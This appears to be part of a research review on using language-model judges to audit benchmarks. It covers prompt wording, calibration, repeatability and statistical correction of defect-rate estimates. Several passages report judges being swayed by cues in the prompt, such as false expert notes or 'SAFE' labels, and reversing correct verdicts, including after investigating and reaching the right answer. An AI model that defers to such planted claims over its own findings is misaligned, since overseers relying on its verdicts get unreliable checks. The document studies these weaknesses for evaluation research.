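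The wording of the question could have a similar effect. A plausible hypothesis is that a judge misses defects when asked whether something is adequate, and reports defects that don't exist when asked to find what is wrong.

In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, the closest direct test, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) had eight models look for security flaws in 435 vulnerable pieces of C and C++ code and 435 sound counterparts. They asked the models in one prompt to "verify that the code follows secure coding guidelines" and in another to "identify potential violations of secure coding guidelines".

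The results supported both parts of the hypothesis. Averaged over the eight models, asking for violations rather than verification raised recall by 19.6 percentage points and the false-alarm rate by 18.3 points. Compared with a neutral prompt, asking for violations raised recall by 16.1 points, while asking for verification lowered it by only 3.5. For the three commercial models, the false-alarm rate rose by about 15 points and recall by only about 11.

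Shahriar and colleagues compare the effect to a volume knob, because the model flags more code without getting better at telling vulnerable code from safe code. But these models could hardly tell the two apart to begin with. Precision stayed close to 50% under all the prompts, which random flagging would achieve when half of the code is vulnerable. Any prompt that makes such a judge flag more code has to raise recall and false alarms about equally. A judge that can recognise the defects might gain much more recall than it loses in specificity.

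The set-up also limited the models' explanations to ten words, which gave them little chance to do better. A "potential violation" of a guideline is a broader category than a vulnerability, so some of the false alarms may have been reasonable answers to the question.

Extra flags can also be right by accident. In another part of the study, GPT-5.2 changed its verdict from safe to vulnerable on nine vulnerable samples when the prompt credited the code to a security expert. It identified the actual flaw in only two of them and was partly right about two more. Scoring by verdict alone would count all nine as improvements.

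Reminding a judge of the harm false alarms cause may be worse than asking it to verify. Average recall was 25 points lower than with the neutral prompt when the prompt included a statement that correctly identifying safe code prevents unnecessary delays. Adding a warning that overlooking flaws could lead to a security breach made almost no difference, perhaps because the models already accounted for that risk.

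### Approval from an author or reviewer

Someone has usually approved a benchmark item already, and a judge might defer to that approval. Shahriar and colleagues asked models to find vulnerabilities in code and varied who had supposedly written it. The five open models' detection rate was about 18 points lower when the supposed author was a principal security engineer than when it was a newly hired junior developer. The rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed by less than five points, and not all in the same direction.

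A previous verdict mattered more for some models. When the prompt stated that an automated analysis had marked the code "SAFE", Claude Sonnet 4.6's recall was 12 points lower than with the neutral prompt. A note that the code had passed its pre-merge security checks lowered recall by only about two points. The "SAFE" label had little effect on GPT-5.2.

A judge that can check the facts can still defer to a false expert opinion. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested four judges that could inspect files, query databases and run code. They gave each judge a note saying that an expert had reviewed the agent's work and reached the opposite verdict to the one the judge had reached without the note. The false note overturned up to 40% of the judges' correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the set of tasks. In roughly 70% of these reversals by the two Claude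 judges, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the expert. Another model classified the reversals, so the exact share is uncertain. People can be swayed too, as when SWE-sweep's reviewers changed their votes after reading the models' reasoning.

On four of the five sets of tasks, a false claim of failure overturned more correct verdicts than a false claim of success. The exception was SWE-bench Verified, where false claims of success overturned more. If the judges were simply lenient, false claims of success would have overturned more verdicts on the other four sets too. The judges seem to agree with whatever claim is in the prompt, so they miss defects when told the work is good and raise false alarms when told it is bad.

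Claude Sonnet 4.6 also reported many more errors when told that a certain kind of error was present than when asked to check for it. An auditor's prompt should therefore ask about defects without implying that they exist. The evidence is limited, because Brown and colleagues had no correct labels for the individual errors and measured only how much the judge's answers changed.

Part of the 40% could be ordinary inconsistency, because a judge sometimes changes its verdict even when the prompt stays the same. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) allows for this by counting only changes beyond chance. Across twelve tests with different biasing cues, the median judge from 2026 changed 9.7 verdicts in 100, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o and 14.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Newer models are not clearly harder to sway, although they may be better at finding defects when the prompt contains no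 biasing cue.

### What carries over to tests and benchmark items

None of these experiments asked a judge whether a test suite or benchmark item was sound. Judging an item differs from judging an answer because the parts of an item can be consistent with one another and still be wrong. For example, an overly strict test can match its reference solution.

Hiding the reference solution might therefore help, but the evidence is mixed. In *SWE-rebench V2*, showing the solution along with the tests lowered one judge's recall, but showing the solution made no measurable difference to Aggarwal and Hu's stronger judges. Neither study settles the question, because they used different models and had judges look for different defects, and the first added the solution and the tests at the same time.

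The studies of coding tasks are only loosely consistent with the hypothesis about wording. With a plain prompt about test quality, GPT-5.6 Luna missed most of the inadequate test suites and raised few false alarms, whereas the auditor in *Veritas*, whose task was to find defects, reported far more than a second model accepted. But the two studies also used different models, items and definitions of a defect, so wording may explain only part of the contrast.

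Judges can look for defects without raising many false alarms. Aggarwal and Hu required their judges to describe a reasonable fix that the tests would reject, and the judges raised very few false alarms, though the cases were unusually clear-cut. Requiring a concrete example may matter more than whether the question is worded positively or negatively.

The two-step method would be easy to adapt to judging tests. A judge could first see only a task's instructions and list what every correct solution must do and which choices the instructions leave open. In a separate call, it would see the tests and look for requirements that aren't on the list. This seems promising for catching overly strict tests, because the judge would commit to an interpretation before seeing the test author's. But it could increase false alarms if the list leaves out something that a developer would find in the repository.

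None of the published experiments described here tests how changing only the question, from "is this adequate?" to "find the defect", affects the same judge's verdicts on the same benchmark items. None tests the effect of attaching a benchmark author's approval to some copies of an item but not others. Either experiment would need both sound and defective items, and should count a flag as correct only if the judge names the real defect.

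## Experiments on confidence and repeatability

Every judge described so far makes mistakes, so it would help to know which verdicts to distrust. Many auditing tools use the judge's confidence for this, but the word covers three different measurements:

- Stated confidence is a number that the judge writes next to its verdict, such as "defective, 90%".
- Verdict-token probability comes from inside the model. A language model writes in short pieces of text called tokens, and it computes a probability for every possible next token, including the one that carries the verdict.
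- The repeat rate is the share of runs on the same input that return the same verdict.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that a model's token probabilities can match its accuracy while its stated confidence doesn't, or the reverse. Token probabilities are getting harder to obtain. Hsiao (2026) says in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* that Anthropic has never offered them for its Claude models, and that Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.0 Pro.

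None of the three is the probability that the verdict is correct. *VERA* (Xu, Razak and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge's reliability as the chance that its verdict matches a verified answer, and points out that a model can strongly prefer a wrong verdict. For example, a judge that treats exact error messages as normal in tests may approve an overly strict test without any sign of doubt.

### Calibration

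A judge is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every level, so that 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence are right. Suppose a judge flags 100 items as defective, each with 90% confidence, and reviewers find real defects in 70 of them. There are 30 false alarms instead of the expected 10, so the judge is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

Now suppose the judge attached 60% to another 100 flags, and 60 of those were right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which groups verdicts by confidence and averages the gaps:

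ECE = Σ (nᵢ / N) × |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|

Here nᵢ is the number of verdicts in group i and N is the total. The example gives 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0, or 10 points.

A maintainer could fix the calibration by reading every "90%" as 70%, but they still wouldn't know which 30 of those flags are wrong. A judge that gave all 200 flags 65% confidence would have no calibration error, because 130 of the 200 are right, but its confidence wouldn't help a maintainer decide which flags to check first. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The judge in the original example scores about 0.55, so its confidence barely helps to separate right flags from wrong ones.

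Calibration on flags also depends on the base rate, because precision depends on it. If the judge in the first worked example stated 67% confidence in every flag, it would be calibrated at a base rate of 25% but overconfident at 5%, where only 24% of its flags were right.

### How overconfident judges are

*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers to questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. One answer in each pair is correct and the other is subtly wrong. The study measured the confidence each model stated, the share of ten runs that agreed with the majority, and, where available, the probability of the verdict token. The last three columns give the calibration error in percentage points.

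| Judge | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Ten repeats | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77% | 12 | 7 | 7 |
| o3-mini | 74% | 16 | 18 | not available |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 18 | 35 | not available |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 26 | 35 | 34 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42% | 47 | 54 | 54 |

The two reasoning models at the top are better calibrated, largely because they are right more often. For the other three, repeating the question gave a worse estimate of confidence than asking the model for a number. Claude Sonnet 4 was right on 64% of the pairs. Its calibration error of 35 points means it returned the same verdict in about 99% of its repeated runs.

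These errors may be somewhat inflated. Random guessing should get half of the pairs right, but Llama got 42% and the weakest model, Mistral-Nemo, got only 20%. Tian and colleagues probably counted a pair as correct only if the judge chose the right answer in both orders of presentation, which guessing would achieve a quarter of the time. If so, they compared the judge's confidence in a single verdict with how often it was right in both orders, a stricter standard than it was asked to meet. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) scored one order at a time and found GPT-4.1 right on 72% of the same pairs.

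Newer models aren't always better calibrated. Hsiao asked ten models whether 2,700 texts were faithful to their sources. With an ordinary prompt, the calibration error was 12.7 points for GPT-5.4, 10.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 13.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 8.0 for the much older GPT-4o. All four had a balanced accuracy between 81% and 83%, so the newer models gained little accuracy over GPT-4o, and they were overconfident.

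On other tasks, stated confidence is quite informative. Li and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra was right on 93% of the JudgeBench pairs, and only 2% of its verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9 were wrong. Its AUROC was 0.91. But they also had three judges look for false statements in 200 free-form responses with no source to check against. GPT-5.4 agreed with the human labels 56% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.96, and GPT-4.1 mini agreed 54% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.94. Some of the human labels may be wrong, but a judge should still be less confident when it can't check the facts.

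Verdict-token probabilities are often even less useful. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) studied judges that return a written analysis and a verdict in JSON, a structured data format common in audit pipelines. For GPT-4.1 mini, at least 99% of the probabilities were above 0.999, whether or not the verdict was right. For three Qwen3.5 models, the probabilities tended to be higher on wrong verdicts. This makes sense if the model has already reached a conclusion in its analysis, because the verdict token then only has to follow from that text, however bad the analysis is.

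### Warnings, recalibration and ensembles

The simplest remedy for overconfidence is to warn the judge about it. Hsiao told the judges that they had "been consistently overconfident in past evaluations" and had them argue for both verdicts before deciding. Calibration error fell for all ten models, for example from 12.7 to 9.1 points for GPT-5.4 and from 13.1 to 11.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Nearly all of the improvement came from the warning. The warning could make a well-calibrated judge underconfident, so it is worth adding only after a test on labelled cases. Hsiao's tests exclude coding and mathematics.

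Recalibration uses labelled cases to adjust a judge's confidence so that it better matches its accuracy. Temperature scaling does this with a single fitted number that makes all the probabilities more or less extreme. (This is not the temperature setting that controls how randomly a model writes.) Li and colleagues tried it on JEV, a commercial judge that returns only label probabilities, and measured the results with a score that penalizes confident mistakes heavily. On new items, the penalty fell from 0.496 to 0.304 for checking facts against a source, but rose from 0.449 to 0.475 on JudgeBench and from 0.192 to 0.216 on a set of easier comparisons.

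The fits used only about 30 to 65 labelled items per task, which may be too few. Two of them made JEV's probabilities less extreme and the third made them more extreme, so a correction fitted to one benchmark could make confidence worse on another. Temperature scaling also can't improve the ranking of yes-or-no verdicts, because it keeps them in the same order.

Ensembles can improve the verdicts themselves. In Tian and colleagues' experiment, a majority vote of several models was right on 80% of the pairs, compared with 77% for the best single model. The vote's calibration error was 11 points. They then tried a "fuser", a model that reads the other judges' verdicts, confidence scores and explanations before it decides. With Qwen3-235B as the fuser, accuracy rose to 86% and calibration error fell to 6 points. The fuser overruled the majority 46 times and was right in 34 of those cases.

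The choice of fuser mattered more than the method. GPT-4o was right on only 50% of the pairs after reading the other models' reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 did worse as a fuser (69%) than as an ordinary judge. Qwen3-235B was the best of the 12 fusers that Tian and colleagues compared on the same 350 pairs, so part of its lead could be luck.

### Asking the same question twice

MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out with software tools, uses one model judge to compare every answer with a list of factual claims. Zhang and colleagues tested this judge on 500 tasks:

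| Input | Correct behaviour | Tasks where the judge failed |
|---|---|---|
| The reference claims, word for word | Accept all claims | 25 |
| Identical input, twice at temperature zero | Same verdict both times | 72 |
| A correct paraphrase of the reference | Accept | 47 |
| Numbers 4% off, with a stated tolerance of 5% | Accept | 100 |
| Numbers 6% off, with the same tolerance | Reject | 40 |

At temperature zero, a model always picks the most probable next token, so identical input should produce identical output. In practice, tiny rounding differences between runs can change the choice when two tokens are almost tied. The judge's 72 changes amount to 14% of the tasks. For comparison, when Zhang and colleagues ran the executable tests of 140 SWE-bench Verified tasks three times each, verdicts changed on two tasks.

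The paraphrases may not have caused all 47 rejections, because the judge didn't fully accept even the exact reference on 25 tasks. Some rejections could also come from the random variation that the repeat test measured. The tolerance errors are easier to fix, because a few lines of code can check whether two numbers are within 5% of each other. That check should be done in code rather than by a language model.

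Other judges are more consistent. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine models on borderline cases in areas such as safety and toxicity. It repeated the same prompt ten times, added a meaningless string of characters and swapped the order of arguments. On average, between 2% and 9% of a model's verdicts changed in these tests. Li and colleagues found that JEV never changed its verdict in 96 repeated requests, but changed four of 48 verdicts when they reworded the instructions. Repeating an identical prompt can therefore make a judge look more dependable than it is.

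### Why agreement doesn't show correctness

When a judge gives opposite verdicts on the same task, at least one of them is wrong. This happened on 72 MCP-Atlas tasks, so at least 72 of the 1,000 verdicts (7%) were errors. The matching verdicts on the other 428 tasks could still be wrong. A judge that always misreads the same line of a test will return the same wrong verdict every time, and a judge that approves everything will also give matching verdicts.

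Asking different models is usually more informative than asking one model repeatedly. *Jagged Judges* compared several ways to predict which verdicts would change when someone challenged the judge. The size of the majority among the nine models predicted this better than the consistency of repeated runs did (the average correlations were 0.59 and 0.42 in magnitude). If an audit can make several calls per item, it probably makes more sense to use different models. But this experiment didn't measure whether the verdicts were right.

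Different models also make the same mistakes. Li and colleagues picked out 311 items that at least ten of 13 judges got wrong. GPT-6 Astra and JEV, which weren't among the 13, both scored 9.6% on these items, although each was right on about 90% of the full set. Models learn from similar text, and a misleading reference solution or a badly worded prompt can affect every member of a panel like SWE-sweep's.

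Some of these shared mistakes were labeling errors. A reviewer examined 26 fact-checking items that both JEV and GPT-6 had supposedly got wrong, and found that the evidence didn't support the label on 24 of them.

### Forced verdicts and abstention

A judge that is 51% sure an item is sound gives the same yes-or-no verdict as one that is 99% sure. In *Jagged Judges*, a single mild expression of doubt changed 14% of yes-or-no verdicts but only 0.5% of ratings on a five-point scale. The comparison favours the scale, because a rating usually had to move by at least two points to count as changed. Still, the result fits the idea that many firm-looking verdicts are close calls.

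A prompt that asks for a five-point severity rating should also ask for confidence separately, even if it already offers a "cannot tell" option. Otherwise, a middle rating could mean either a definite but minor defect or a possible serious one, and these need different follow-up.

Abstention means that the judge, or the software around it, declines to give a verdict on doubtful cases and passes them to someone else. Qi and colleagues decided which cases to pass on by checking whether the steps in the judge's written reasoning supported the verdict and whether the quotations appeared in the source. They combined these signals with a formula fitted to labelled cases. On three kinds of factual check at the job site Indeed, with GPT-5.4 mini as the judge, sending 17–23% of verdicts to people caught 71–88% of the errors. Qi and colleagues chose the cut-off that worked best on their data, so results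 on new cases might be worse. With GPT-4.1 mini, the method was slightly worse than chance at ranking verdicts about exaggerated claims.

Li and colleagues sent the comparisons JEV was uncertain about to GPT-6. In a set of 1,610 comparisons, 31% went to GPT-6, and the combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone at 41% of the cost. On two harder sets of tasks, 74% had to go to GPT-6 for the combination to match GPT-6 alone. An audit of difficult benchmark items would probably also leave many cases for the stronger judge or the human reviewers.

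Abstaining when confidence is low doesn't prevent errors that a judge makes with high confidence. Among JEV's verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9, 7.9% were wrong when the wrong answer was written more elaborately, compared with 1.5% when the right answer was. A polished but incorrect reference solution in a benchmark item could mislead a judge in a similar way, although none of these experiments tested that.

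### Confidence labels in benchmark audits

Tu and colleagues say their confidence figures are uncalibrated. They also use the figures to sort BenchGuard's findings into three groups: "confirmed" at 0.8 or above, "likely" from 0.55 to 0.79, and "possible" from 0.3 to 0.54. They leave the final decision to experts.

"Confirmed" is a poor label because nobody has confirmed anything at that stage. In Zhang and colleagues' audit of official graders, "confirmed" meant that a counterexample had exposed the defect. A maintainer who saw both reports could easily give the word the same weight in each.

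The labels would be more useful with a measured accuracy beside them. Reviewers could check a random sample of findings from each group, and if 30 of 50 "confirmed" findings were right, the report could give that group's accuracy as about 60%. They would need to check the figure again on each new benchmark. Lowering the 0.3 cut-off during such a test would also be worthwhile, because otherwise nobody can tell how many real defects the model found and then dropped.

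## Estimating defect rates from imperfect verdicts

With some labels from human reviewers, evaluators can correct a judge's flag rate for its errors, but the resulting estimate of the defect rate is often much less certain than they might expect from the number of verdicts.

### Correcting the flag rate

Suppose a share d of the items is defective, and the judge has recall r and specificity s. Its flags consist of the defects it catches and the sound items it wrongly flags, so its flag rate f is:

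f = dr + (1 − d)(1 − s)

Solving for d gives the true rate:

d = (f + s − 1) / (r + s − 1)

Statisticians call this the Rogan-Gladen correction, after the two researchers who published it in 1978. The regression that Jain and colleagues used to correct for agreement bias starts from the same equation. In the first worked example, a judge with a recall of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.9 flagged 22.5% of 1,000 items. The correction gives (0.225 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.6 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.125/0.5, or 25%, the true rate.

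This works only if the specificity is accurate. The table shows the effect of using a slightly wrong value when the true specificity is 0.90. The last column uses the version of the example in which 5% of the items are defective and the judge flags 12.5%.

| Specificity used | Estimate, 25% defective | Estimate, 5% defective |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 17% | below zero |
| 0.88 | 22% | 1% |
| 0.90 | 25% | 5% |
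| 0.92 | 28% | 9% |
| 0.95 | 32% | 14% |

Errors in recall affect the estimate less. Using a recall of 0.55 or 0.65 instead of 0.60 moves the 25% estimate only to 28% or 23%. Specificity matters more because most items are sound, so a small change in the false-alarm rate affects many of them. Specificity is also hard to measure precisely enough. Even with 150 labelled sound items, a measured specificity of 90% is uncertain by about five points in either direction.

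The estimate is negative whenever the judge flags a smaller share of items than its false-alarm rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs drawn from reviews of scientific papers were similar. On labelled pairs, it recognised 61 of 70 similar ones and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. Its false-alarm rate, based on only three errors, was therefore 3.2%, and the study sets any estimate to zero when the judge calls fewer than 3.2% of pairs similar.

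If a judge flags nothing, the correction cannot produce a positive estimate of the defect rate, whatever values are used for recall and specificity. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge reported no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23.

### How wide the interval is

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the flag rate, the recall and the specificity. With "positive" meaning defective, the variance of the estimate is roughly:

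[ f(1 − f)/n + (1 − d)² s(1 − s)/m₀ + d² r(1 − r)/m₁ ] / (r + s − 1)²

Here n is the number of items that have only a verdict, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled items that proved sound and defective, respectively. The 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of this variance on either side of the estimate, with small adjustments for small samples. A small denominator is the main cause of wide intervals. The denominator is 0.25 for the judge in the example, which quadruples the variance, and it approaches zero as the judge approaches random guessing.

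Suppose reviewers label a random 200 of the 1,000 items and find 50 defective. The judge had flagged 30 of those 50, along with 15 of the 150 sound items. Lee and colleagues' method then puts the defect rate between 14% and 37%. The 200 labels alone would put it between 19% and 31%, so adding the judge's verdicts on the other 800 items makes the estimate less precise. This happens because the method uses the labels only to measure the judge's recall and specificity, and doesn't use the fact that a quarter of the labelled items were defective.

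According to Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge with equal recall and specificity needs about 88% on both for the corrected estimate to beat one from the labels alone at a base rate of 25%, even with unlimited verdicts. At a base rate of 5%, it needs about 96%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, met the equivalent requirement, though GPT-4.1 mini did on an easier benchmark. Aggarwal and Hu's panel achieved 89% recall and 96% specificity on clear-cut cases, which would be enough at a base rate of 25% if it could do as well on less clear ones.

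The correction is more useful when the labels come from outside the benchmark, such as from a set of tasks with known defects. The share of defective items in that set can be very different from the share in the benchmark, because the formula uses the set only to estimate the judge's recall and specificity. But both rates must be the same on the new benchmark, and there is good reason to doubt that they will be.

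Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had one judge, Gemma 4 31B, grade two models' answers to the same biology questions. The sum r + s − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge, was 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.53 for the other's. In his simulations, applying the judge's error rates on one model's answers to another model's could make a comparison less accurate than using the raw verdicts. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) notes that a larger labelled set narrows the interval but doesn't remove the assumption that the error rates measured on it apply elsewhere.

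### Reviewing flagged and unflagged items

A more direct method is to review a random sample of the flagged items and another of the unflagged ones. It doesn't require any error rates from elsewhere. Suppose a judge flags 120 of 500 tasks, and reviewers check 60 flagged and 80 unflagged tasks:

| Group | Tasks | Reviewed | Defective | Estimated defects in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 60 | 42 (70%) | 84 |
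| Unflagged | 380 | 80 | 4 (5%) | 19 |
| Total | 500 | 140 | 46 | 103 |

An estimated 103 of the benchmark's tasks, or 21%, are defective. The judge flagged an estimated 84 of them, which gives it a recall of 82%, and its precision is 70%. Dividing the 46 defects by the 140 reviews would give a defect rate of 33%, which is far too high because reviewers checked half of the flagged tasks but only about a fifth of the others.

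The recall figure depends heavily on the four defects found in the sample of unflagged tasks. A 95% interval for 4 in 80 runs from about 1.4% to 12.3%, or 5 to 47 missed defects among the 380 unflagged tasks. Recall could therefore be from about 64% to 94%, even if the estimate of 84 defects among the flagged tasks is right. This range is slightly too wide because the sample covers a fifth of the unflagged tasks. Uncertainty about the flagged tasks would move recall only between about 78% and 84%.

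*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes the same difficulty in a study of job postings labelled by AI. False flags are easy to measure because the flagged group is small, but misses are harder because they are scattered among the many unflagged postings. If 13% of postings belong to the category of interest and the model misses 55% of those, a random sample of 250 postings contains only about 18 misses.

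Reviewers' mistakes can matter too. If they wrongly call 5% of sound tasks defective, they would report about four defects among 80 unflagged tasks even if there were none. The judge's true recall could then be close to 100%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that when the reviewers' reliability is unknown, one label per item generally isn't enough to establish the true rate. Establishing it requires repeated labels, an agreed final decision on disputed items, or further assumptions.

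### When reviewers find nothing

Reviewers sometimes find no defects in a sample. If a share d of the items is defective, the chance of drawing n sound items in a row is (1 − d)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for d gives the largest defect rate still reasonably compatible with the result. Except in very small samples, this rate is close to 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three. If reviewers find no defects in 50 items, the true rate could still be about 6%.

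For example, no bug in SWE-sweep's sample of 50 drew more than one objection to the fairness of its tests. Even if requiring at least two objections identified unfair tests perfectly, this result would be compatible with roughly 240 of the benchmark's 4,068 bugs having unfair tests.

The rule assumes that reviewers notice every defect. If their recall is r, the limit is about 3/(rn). Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, used models to search records of agents' attempts for signs of benchmark flaws. They calculated that ruling out a flaw rate of 5% takes about 75 clean records if people review them, assuming 80% recall, and 120 if a model does, assuming 50% recall. Both figures are equivalent to 60 reviews with perfect recall, which give a limit of 3/60, or 5%.

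Finding no defects in a sample of unflagged items also limits how many the judge could have missed. If all 80 tasks sampled in the earlier example had been sound, the 380 unflagged tasks could still contain up to about 14 missed defects, so recall would be at least about 86%.

### What 73% precision means for a 25.7% headline

Auto Benchmark Audit flagged major issues in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks, and reviewers who checked 56 major findings judged 73% strictly right. Multiplying the two rates gives 19%, which is at best an estimate of the share of tasks that the auditor correctly flagged. It doesn't estimate the share that are defective, because it leaves out every defect that the auditor missed.

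The flag rate equals the true defect rate only when precision equals recall, because the false alarms then exactly replace the missed defects. If the 73% precision held throughout, the headline would be right with a recall of 73%, too high with a better recall and too low with a worse one:

| Recall | Implied share of defective tasks |
|---|---|
| 90% | 21% |
| 73% | 25.7% |
| 67% | 28% |
| 50% | 38% |

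The auditor's recall on Terminal-Bench 2 was 67% when it had records of agents' attempts. The headline defect rate comes from audits without such records, and those audits found only about half of the major issues found with them. The true rate could therefore be well above the headline rate, even though a quarter of the checked findings were wrong.

The 73% precision estimate is based on only 56 findings, so its 95% interval runs from about 60% to 84%, which puts the correctly flagged share of tasks between 15% and 22%. The estimate is also per finding, whereas the headline figure counts tasks. Wang and colleagues report 14,024 major findings on 8,819 flagged tasks, so some tasks have several findings, and such a task is defective if any one of them is right. Precision per task could therefore be higher than 73%.

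The true defect rate could also be lower, because the sample contained no medical or safety benchmarks, which account for 38% of the flagged tasks. If only half of those flags were right, the correctly flagged share would be 17%, not 19%. Checking the headline figure would require a random sample of flagged tasks from all the benchmarks and another of unflagged tasks.

### Combining many verdicts with few labels

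Prediction-powered inference also starts from the judge's flag rate, but uses human labels to estimate how far off it is. Reviewers label a random sample of the benchmark, and the estimate is:

flag rate on the unlabelled items + average of (label − verdict) on the labelled items

Each label or verdict is 1 for "defective" and 0 for "sound". In the example with 200 labels, reviewers found 50 defects and the judge flagged 45, so the judge's count was five too low. The correction is 5/200, or 2.5 percentage points, which raises the estimate from 22.5% to 25%. This calculation doesn't require separate estimates of recall or specificity.

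A tuned version gives the judge less weight if its verdicts are poor:

labelled defect rate + λ × (flag rate on the unlabelled items − flag rate on the labelled items)

Setting λ = 1 gives the plain version, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the judge's verdicts. The adjustment makes sense because a random sample with unusually many flagged items probably also has unusually many defects. In the example, the best λ is about 0.43. If the judge had flagged 27.5% of the labelled items and 22.5% of the rest, the tuned estimate would be about two percentage points below the labelled defect rate.

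The methods give quite different intervals from the same 200 labels and 800 additional verdicts:

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 25% | ± 6.0 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 25% | about ± 11.6 |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | 25% | ± 6.5 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 25% | ± 5.3 |

These figures treat the benchmark as a sample from a larger pool of similar items. For these 1,000 items alone, all four intervals would be somewhat narrower.

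In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that even the plain version is at least as precise as the Rogan-Gladen correction when samples are large. They also had GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 predict which of two answers people had preferred, with 40 to 50 human labels for each comparison. The Rogan-Gladen intervals were on average 76 to 96 points wide, so they ruled out little. The tuned intervals were 27 to 30 points wide and contained the true value about as often as they should.

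The choice between prediction-powered inference and the Rogan-Gladen correction depends mainly on where the labels come from. Prediction-powered inference needs labels from a random sample of the benchmark under audit. Lee and colleagues show that its estimate is biased if the labels come from a collection with a different share of defects. The Rogan-Gladen correction still works in that case if the judge's recall and specificity are the same in both collections.

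Very small samples are risky with any method. The software package presented in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) requires at least 15 human labels to calculate anything. Arawjo also recommends checking the squared correlation between labels and verdicts, and considers a judge worthwhile at 0.4 or above and too poor to use below 0.2. The judge in the first worked example scores 0.27 at a base rate of 25% and 0.11 at 5%.

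### How many labels a judge can save

The same squared correlation, ρ², limits how many labels any judge can save. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that n random labels plus unlimited verdicts can't give a more precise estimate than n/(1 − ρ²) random labels alone. The proof covers every unbiased method that uses only yes-or-no labels and verdicts.

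If a judge scoring a model's answers agrees with the true scores no more often than the model answers correctly, ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at best double the value of the labels. In the paper's experiments on existing benchmarks, the gain was usually well below that. The judge more than doubled the labels' value mainly when strong models judged much weaker ones.

An audit doesn't score a model, but the same algebra applies with "sound" in place of "correct". The condition is then that the judge is no more accurate than one that approves everything, whose accuracy equals the share of sound items. Many judges meet this condition when defects are rare. In Song and Park's test on MMLU questions, the judge's accuracy was 96.8%, while approving everything would have scored 97.6%. Their counts give a ρ² of about 0.15, so 100 labels combined with unlimited verdicts would be worth at most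 about 117 labels alone.

A judge that beats this baseline can exceed the twofold limit, but usually doesn't. The judge in the first worked example is 82.5% accurate, compared with 75% for approving everything, and it makes 100 labels worth at most 137. Aggarwal and Hu's panel would make 100 labels worth about 350 at a base rate of 25%, if its results on clear-cut cases held.

Dorner and colleagues also assume that reviewers label a uniformly random sample of items. The two-part sample isn't uniform, because it includes a larger share of the flagged tasks than of the unflagged ones. Its 140 reviews estimate the total number of defects about as precisely as 300 random reviews would without a judge, which is slightly more than a twofold gain. With uniform random sampling, the same judge could achieve at most a 1.9-fold gain.

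Using earlier results to choose which item to label next can further reduce the number of human labels needed. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested such a method on estimating the share of misinformation among news headlines. The method needed 616 human labels to reach a set precision, compared with 742 for the next best method.

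The limit applies only to estimating the defect rate. A judge that saves very little of that work can still be a great help to a maintainer who wants to find and repair defective items. In the two-part example, reviewing all 120 flagged tasks would uncover about 84 defects, while reviewing 120 random tasks would uncover about 25.

### Why kappa falls when defects are rare

In the first worked example, kappa fell from 0.52 to 0.29 when the base rate dropped from 25% to 5%. Writing kappa in terms of the defect rate d and the flag rate f shows why:

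κ = 2d(1 − d)(r + s − 1) / [d(1 − f) + f(1 − d)]

As defects become rare, the numerator shrinks towards zero but the denominator doesn't, because the judge still wrongly flags some sound items. The table extends the example to other base rates, with recall still at 0.6 and specificity at 0.9. Its last column gives the limit from Dorner and colleagues' formula.

| Base rate | Precision | Kappa | Most that 100 labels can be worth |
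|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 0.50 | 138 |
| 25% | 67% | 0.52 | 137 |
| 10% | 40% | 0.41 | 121 |
| 5% | 24% | 0.29 | 112 |
| 1% | 6% | 0.09 | 103 |

This judge is exactly as good at recognising a defect at a kappa of 0.09 as it was at 0.52, even though 0.09 looks close to guessing. The low value does correctly indicate that most of its flags are now wrong.

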